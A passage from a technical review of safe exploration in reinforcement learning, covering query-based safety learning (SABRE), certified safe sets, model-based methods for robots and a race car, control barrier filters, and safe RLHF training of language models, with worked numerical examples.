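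Roderick and colleagues knew how both games worked and supplied suitable analogies, so the results do not show what happens when an analogy is wrong. Suppose wind blows only at the height of the real rope. A walker who has been told the ropes are identical could practise for years without discovering the wind, and ASE would certify the crossing as safe. An incorrect τ can do less damage, because slips rarer than assumed can still occur during practice. In 28,000 practice steps, the walker would almost certainly see a slip that happens once in 1,000 steps, but would probably not see one that happens once in a million.

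### Asking someone who knows

A robot vacuum cleaner cannot safely practise on stairs, but its owner knows that it must not drive down them. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that can use such knowledge by querying between episodes whether an action is safe. It can query any action in a state that the robot has visited, including actions the robot has not tried. The robot can therefore stop at the top of the stairs and learn later whether driving forward would have been safe.

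A robot cannot ask its owner about every situation, so it has to generalise from the answers. SABRE starts with a class of possible safety rules and assumes that one of them is correct. Suppose the robot measures the drop in the floor ahead and knows that driving forward is safe up to some unknown depth. The owner says that a drop of 1 centimetre is safe and one of 9 centimetres is not. The rules that fit these answers disagree only between 1 and 9 centimetres. If the owner then says that 5 centimetres is unsafe, this *region of disagreement* shrinks to between 1 and 5. Ten questions, each about the middle of the remaining range, would narrow the original 8 centimetres to less than a tenth of a millimetre.

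The robot first has to find drops of the right size. SABRE gives it an artificial reward of 1 for reaching states in the region of disagreement and trains it with any standard learning algorithm. During this training the robot may use only policies that are safe under every remaining rule. SABRE then runs the trained policy for a batch of episodes and queries whether the uncertain actions in the visited states are safe. It does this for H rounds, one for each step of the episode, because each round can determine which actions are safe one step deeper. It optimises the real reward only after these rounds.

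The robot must also start with a policy that takes a safe action in every state, such as standing still or handing control to an expert. This requirement is stronger than DOPE's, whose baseline only has to keep the expected cost within the limit, and it excludes situations like the loose gravel at the cliff, where every action ends in a fall.

With high probability, the number of labels is at most of the order

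|A| · H² · d · θ² · V · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ),

leaving out further logarithmic factors. V measures how flexible the class of safety rules is, and it is 1 for a single unknown limit. The factor d is the number of policies needed to cover everything that safe policies can visit, and θ describes how fast the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining rules get closer to the truth. Making ε a hundred times smaller, from 0.1 to 0.001, triples the bound on the number of labels, while the bound on the number of episodes grows at least a hundredfold. On the three-by-three board, 36 labels would settle everything. The bound matters for robots that see the world through a camera and hardly ever encounter exactly the same state twice.

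Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated problem with five steps per episode. One path earned little reward but provided useful information about safety, and SABRE explored it first. After 7,000 episodes, it had found a nearly optimal policy without taking any unsafe actions, and had queried the safety of only 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard learner without safety checks found an equally good policy but took many unsafe actions during training.

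The safety guarantee is absolute as long as the class contains the correct rule and all the answers are right. Bennett and colleagues call the first condition a major limitation. If a power cord lies on a level floor, every rule about the size of the drop classifies driving over it as safe, so the rules agree and the robot never asks. A wrong answer can be just as harmful. If the owner carelessly says that a drop of 8 centimetres is safe, the robot will accept every smaller drop without asking again.

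### Safe ground that the robot cannot prove safe

Suppose the robot on soft ground starts on a firm plain, and a strip three metres wide with a firmness of 2.5 separates it from another. The whole strip is above the threshold of 2, so the robot could cross it without sinking. But it moves in one-metre squares and can measure firmness only to within 0.1. To certify the next square, it must stand on one with a firmness of more than

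2 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.6.

The robot can enter the first square of the strip from the firm ground, but from there it cannot certify that the second is safe. With squares of ten centimetres, it could cross a strip with a firmness of 2.15. It still could not cross one with a firmness of 2.1, although that ground is also safe.

The SafeMDP theorem allows for this limit by guaranteeing only that the robot explores all the ground it can certify step by step from the initial safe set at the chosen accuracy. If the near plain offers a reward of 1 and the far plain a reward of 100, a robot that never leaves the near plain still meets the guarantee. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that its method explores as much as safety permits, up to a set tolerance, but that method also has to start from a known safe set.

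If the agent can practise a similar jump within its safe set, ASE can cross a gap that would stop SafeMDP. It stalls when some part of the route back is unlike anything in the current safe set. The theorem assumes that this never happens in the region the agent is supposed to explore. Roderick and colleagues explain that without this assumption, the agent could stop expanding its safe set and perform poorly forever.

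An agent that is allowed to enter any area where it can stay safe, even without a proven way back, can get stuck there. If no safe way back exists, this need not hurt its score, because even the best safe policy would have to stay. But the area may have a safe exit that the agent has not yet proved safe, which makes it what Roderick and colleagues call a "False Safe Island". If the island is small and has nothing similar to the exit to practise on, the agent can never prove that the exit is safe. It would then stay forever, while a better-informed agent would leave and collect more reward elsewhere.

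The owner can tell SABRE whether the next step is safe, so SABRE doesn't need to prove a strip's safety from its surroundings. As the answers accumulate, it can explore everything that safe actions can reach. Bennett and colleagues also bound the reward lost to the remaining uncertainty. If no safe policy has more than a probability U of meeting a state with an unsettled action, limiting the robot to certified policies lowers expected reward by at most H·U, where H is the number of steps and each step gives at most 1 unit of reward. For ten steps and U = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.1. The robot still cannot visit places it can reach only through an unsafe action, however much reward they hold.

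## How well does safe exploration work on robots and other continuous systems?

Most of the methods so far count visits to states, but a real robot hardly ever enters exactly the same state twice. The state of a small race car might consist of seven numbers and its action of two more. Dividing the range of each number into ten parts gives a billion combinations. At 60 steps per second, the car would have to drive nonstop for more than six months to visit each combination once.

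### Predictions instead of counts

In a continuous system, the learner therefore fits a model to its data and uses an estimate of the model's error in place of the visit counts. The next state is f(s,a) plus random noise, where the function f is unknown. From the data so far, the learner computes a prediction μ(s,a) and a standard deviation σ(s,a), which is small near earlier measurements and large far away from them. The confidence set contains every function f with

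|f(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ β·σ(s,a) for all s and a,

where the inequality applies to each coordinate of the state separately. If the model predicts that the car will be 2 metres from a wall, with σ = 0.1 and β = 3, the predicted distance may be off by up to 0.3 metres. In a small problem, the uncertainty about a state-action pair shrinks only with visits to that pair. Here it also shrinks with visits to similar pairs, so a turn at 2 metres per second provides information about the same turn at 2.1.

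The theorems for Gaussian processes assume a known upper bound B on the RKHS norm of the unknown function f, which measures how rough f is. SafeMDP makes the same assumption about a different unknown function.

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) used a Gaussian process to find and gradually enlarge a region in which a robot remains stable. But *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) points out that someone had to reset the system by hand at every time step, so the method still relied on a kind of generative model.

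### How the safe zone and the model limit each other

A robot can collect data only where it can already go safely, and the size of that region depends on the data it has. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, analyse this dependence for deterministic systems. Their *uncertain model* maps each state-action pair to the set of next states that are still possible. A *feasible zone* is a safe set like the one in the cliff example, but it must be closed under every transition that the data still allow.

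Suppose a robot moves along a track that ends in a drop just beyond the 10-metre mark. It can always stand still, and it knows that a step forward covers between 0 and 3 metres. At first, the feasible zone therefore contains the step forward only up to the 7-metre mark. There the robot measures a step of 1 metre. If the length of a step can change by at most 0.5 metres per metre of track, a step from the 8.33-metre mark covers at most 1.67 metres, so the zone grows to that point. Measuring 1 metre again there extends the zone to 8.78 metres, the next such measurement extends it to 8.93, and so on towards 9.

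Yang, Zheng and Li alternate between two calculations, one for the largest zone that the current model allows and one for the least uncertain model that data from this zone can provide. They prove that the zone never shrinks, the model never becomes less certain, and the process ends in an equilibrium where neither can improve. They also prove that the zone could never grow without some assumption of continuity, because data from inside it would provide no information about the outside. The equilibrium can still exclude safe areas, such as the strip that the robot on soft ground could cross but not certify as safe.

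Computing the least uncertain model exactly is NP-hard, so the SEE algorithm approximates it. On standard control tasks, SEE reached an equilibrium within a few iterations and without violations. However, it assumes that a run can begin in any state the user chooses, so the robot does not have to travel to the edge of the zone.

### Guarding against the worst plausible model

When outcomes are random and the limit applies to the expected cost, a cautious robot should use a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays within the limit under every model in the confidence set. Checking a policy this way means finding the worst of infinitely many models, which no practical algorithm can do exactly for most continuous systems.

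As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, start from a set of policies that are known to be safe. They add a new policy to the set if

worst-case cost of a policy in the set + largest possible difference in cost between the two ≤ limit.

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and a policy in the safe set has a cost of at most 6 under every plausible model. Another policy is then safe if its cost can differ from the first one's by at most 4. If more data reduce the worst case from 6 to 5, policies whose cost can differ by up to 5 also become safe to use. ActSafe therefore begins with a fixed number of episodes in which it ignores the reward and follows the safe policy with the most model uncertainty along its path, much as SWEET does in small problems. It starts to seek reward after these episodes.

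With high probability, every episode's expected cost is within the limit. The final policy is nearly as good as the best one the robot can reach by repeatedly enlarging the set. The number of exploration episodes in the theorem grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64. The version that As and colleagues run estimates the worst case with a heuristic.

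In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee for an algorithm that a computer can run. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number of models at random from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit under each one. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be within a small distance ζ of the true function everywhere, and the stricter limit allows for the remaining difference. As data arrive, the algorithm trims each sample to fit the confidence set.

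The number of samples M has to satisfy

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp( −d·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)) ) ),

where d is the number of state coordinates and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. A cart that balances a pole has four coordinates. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 8,900 samples even if we leave out φ(ζ). For seven coordinates it gives 3.6 million.

Including φ(ζ) makes these numbers even larger, because ζ has to be tiny. SBSRL tightens the cost limit by ζ·√d·T²·c/σ_w, where d is the number of coordinates, T the number of steps per episode, c the maximum cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. For four coordinates, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, this is 200,000 times ζ. Tightening the limit by no more than 1 would require one of the samples to match the true function to within five millionths everywhere. Vignola and colleagues describe their formula as a conservative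 worst case and find that far fewer samples suffice in practice.

SBSRL also explores differently from ActSafe. It seeks reward from the first episode, but its policy must pass through states and actions whose total uncertainty reaches a set minimum. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet it, because the model is then accurate enough for all of them. The theorem compares the final policy only with those connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies, so it excludes any better policy that can be reached only through unsafe ones.

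### Handing over to a safe baseline

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, needs a pessimistic cost estimate for only one policy, a safe baseline that they call a policy prior. The robot tries out a more ambitious policy and checks before every action whether

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the baseline < limit.

If the check fails, the baseline chooses the action instead. Suppose the limit is 10, the car has already incurred a cost of 4, and the pessimistic estimate for the rest is 5. The total is 9, so the car can go ahead. If it then hits something at a cost of 3 and the estimate stays at 5, the total rises to 12 and the baseline takes over.

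SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty proportional to σ(s,a) to the cost of each step. This removes the need to search for the worst model, but the penalty used in the proof is very large. With seven state coordinates, noise of 0.1, β = 3, a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the penalty is about 10,800 times σ, so an uncertainty of only 0.001 adds about 11 to the cost of a step. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat the size of the penalty as a setting and try several values.

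The ambitious policy trains in the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the baseline would take over, and the policy then receives the lowest reward that the baseline could plausibly earn from there. The policy learns to avoid situations that trigger the baseline unless it has no better option. A bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes makes it explore.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's expected cost stays within the limit with high probability. They also bound the regret, whereas the theorems for ActSafe and SBSRL concern only the final policy's reward. The regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if f is smooth enough, but the constant can be enormous. It includes the factor exp(D²/2v²), where D is the largest distance between two actions and v measures how much the baseline varies its actions at random. With two controls that each range from −1 to 1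 and v = 0.3, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁹, so the bound is too loose to estimate how long a real car has to practise.

### Violations in the experiments

The three teams tested their algorithms as follows:

| Source | Test | Learned model | Violations of the cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | pendulum and cart-pole, simulated | Gaussian process | none |
| Vignola and colleagues | pendulum and cart-pole, simulated | Gaussian process | none in the main tests |
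| As and colleagues | navigation by camera, simulated | neural networks | some, but far fewer than with other methods |
| Wendl and colleagues | five control tasks, simulated | neural networks | none |
| Vignola and colleagues | five control tasks, simulated | neural networks | none |
| Wendl and colleagues | race car, real | neural networks | none |
| Vignola and colleagues | race car, real | neural networks | none |

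The tests with Gaussian processes match the theorems most closely. In the pendulum task, the robot has to swing a pendulum upright without letting it turn too fast, and in the cart-pole task, the cart must not move too far to the side. The ActSafe and SBSRL experiments also included a version that used the prediction μ without its uncertainty, and that version broke the limit. Because of its caution, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the unsafe versions. SBSRL came close to the best possible reward and learned the pendulum task faster than two versions of ActSafe.

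Even these runs depart from the theory. SBSRL used 30 sampled models, and its planner penalised violations instead of excluding them. In the main tests, it also drew a new random error at every step of a simulated run, which is faster than sampling whole functions but doesn't match the theorem. When Vignola and colleagues compared sampling methods, drawing new functions before each episode led to small violations in the cart-pole task.

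### When neural networks replace the Gaussian process

For tasks with many dimensions or camera images, all three teams use an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained to make the same predictions. Where the networks disagree, the robot treats the model as uncertain. But the networks can all be wrong in the same way, so the true dynamics may lie outside the range of their predictions. Vignola and colleagues state that the neural version of SBSRL "does not inherit the GP theorems".

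Untrained networks cannot keep a robot safe, so ActSafe starts with a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations do not count. This period, which As and colleagues liken to practice under supervision, makes up less than 5 per cent of all the data ActSafe collects. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the limit much less than the other methods in the navigation tasks. An older algorithm, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but was much less safe. In three harder tasks, where the robot gets a reward only at the goal, ActSafe exceeded the limit once.

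SOOPER starts from a baseline trained in a simulator with somewhat different physics, for example with a longer pole or stronger motors. On all five tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and its reward was about as high as, or higher than, that of any comparison method that also stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues estimated this cost from batches of 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the limit. The cost also stayed within the limit when they added random noise of up to an eighth of the full range to the robot's actions, which the theorem does not cover.

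A good baseline also speeds up learning. In one navigation test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal that the baseline had learned to reach. A robot that learned its new policy from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes, even with the baseline to protect it. A robot that started from the baseline and braked in emergencies was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

Vignola and colleagues first trained SBSRL on recorded data from a mediocre policy, which could itself be unsafe, and then let it explore. They ran each task 25 times with an ensemble of five networks. SBSRL stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the safe comparison methods, including SOOPER. A version that applied the limit to the average of the networks' cost estimates, rather than to each network's estimate, earned about as much reward but was less reliably safe. Neural networks therefore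 do not have to cause violations, but the evidence comes from a few benchmark tasks, and As and Krause co-wrote all three papers.

### A real race car

Both hardware experiments use a remote-controlled car that has to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. It receives 60 commands per second, and delays in the controls and the cameras make it hard to steer. The cost is the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions.

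SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as this policy, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout all five repetitions. In a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues instead trained the starting policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

SBSRL also started with 25,000 steps of driving recorded under a safe but mediocre policy, then trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It increased the reward and kept the cost within the limit, while the version that averaged the networks had higher costs.

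These experiments show that a robot can improve through real-world practice while keeping its costs low, but they are a mild test of safety. The limit allows light contact with the tyres, which does little harm, and a person can return the car to the start after each episode. The SBSRL and SOOPER studies report average costs over a few repetitions. Even if none of SBSRL's 225 practice episodes had exceeded the limit, we could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1.3 per cent of such episodes would exceed it.

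### The cost of computing the uncertainty

Gaussian processes have better guarantees than neural networks, but the computing time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Doubling the number of measurements makes an update take eight times as long, and a car that records 60 measurements per second collects 3,600 in a minute.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. For each state, its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores the sum of the weighted measurements and the sum of the weights. A new measurement changes these sums only for states within a fixed radius, so an update takes the same time no matter how much data the robot has.

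The average mixes measurements from different places, so it has an error that more data cannot remove. On the soft ground where firmness changes by up to 0.5 per metre, a radius of 2 metres can leave an error of 1. On artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, CoLSafe-MDP still found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without a violation. But like SafeMDP, it requires a finite list of states and exact knowledge of where each action leads, so it can help a rover with a map but not a car whose skidding behaviour is still unknown.

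### Practising in simulation with a safety filter

Another option is to do all the dangerous practice in a simulator. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid robot this way and adds a *safety filter*, which corrects unsafe actions before the simulated robot carries them out.

The user defines a function h that is positive where the robot is safe, such as its distance from an obstacle. The filter then changes each proposed movement as little as possible so that h falls no faster than α·h per second. With α = 2, a robot 1 metre from a wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and at half a metre the limit drops to 1 metre per second. This condition makes h a *control barrier function*, the CBF in the method's name.

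A robot trained with only a filter may depend on it, because the policy never has to learn to avoid the mistakes the filter corrects. CBF-RL therefore also rewards the policy for proposing movements that are already safe. After training, the policy ran without the filter on a real Unitree G1 robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would make a policy trained without CBF-RL fail.

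The theorem in *CBF-RL* shows that a filter designed for continuous time still works, with a small error, when the simulator advances in short steps. It applies to a point whose velocity the controller can set directly, not to the humanoid's full dynamics, and it does not cover what the policy does once the filter is removed. The humanoid also no longer learns in the real world, so it cannot correct mistakes that come from the simulator. SOOPER uses its simulator only to get a first policy and then keeps learning on the real car.

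A filter could stay on while a robot learns in the real world. But As and colleagues object that the robot may be safe and still explore very badly, because the filter only blocks actions and doesn't direct the robot towards useful data.

### Keeping a language model safe during training

The same problem arises when developers train a language model on human judgments of its responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people may inspect or even use the intermediate versions, so these must be harmless as well as the final one. Their method, ZO-LBPG, also has to run slightly altered copies of the model, which can be unsafe even if the model itself is safe. It shows people responses from the model and from a copy, asks which are better, and uses the answers to decide how to change the model's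 parameters.

ZO-LBPG maximises

helpfulness + η · Σᵢ log(mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the amount by which average harmlessness exceeds the i-th requirement, and η is a small positive number. The slope of the logarithm is 1/mᵢ, so a constraint pushes back ten times as hard at a margin of 0.01 as at 0.1. Since the method has to estimate these margins from yes-or-no judgments, it uses the lowest plausible values and keeps each update small enough not to cross a boundary. It also generates the two responses in a comparison with the same random numbers, which removes differences that have nothing to do with the altered parameters.

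With high probability, every version that ZO-LBPG runs meets all the requirements on average, including the altered copies. As with DOPE, this takes a safe starting point, here a model that already meets each requirement with a known margin. The number of human judgments is of the order

1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷,

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. For a tiny model with 1,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, this is 10²² judgments, not counting constants. The first term does not depend on the size of the model, but for 1,000 parameters it is the larger one only when ε is below 10⁻¹⁵.

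In experiments on a small artificial problem and a language-model task, ZO-LBPG kept all its safety margins positive throughout training. A method that adjusts a penalty on harm as it learns repeatedly broke the safety limits but came closer than ZO-LBPG to the best possible reward.
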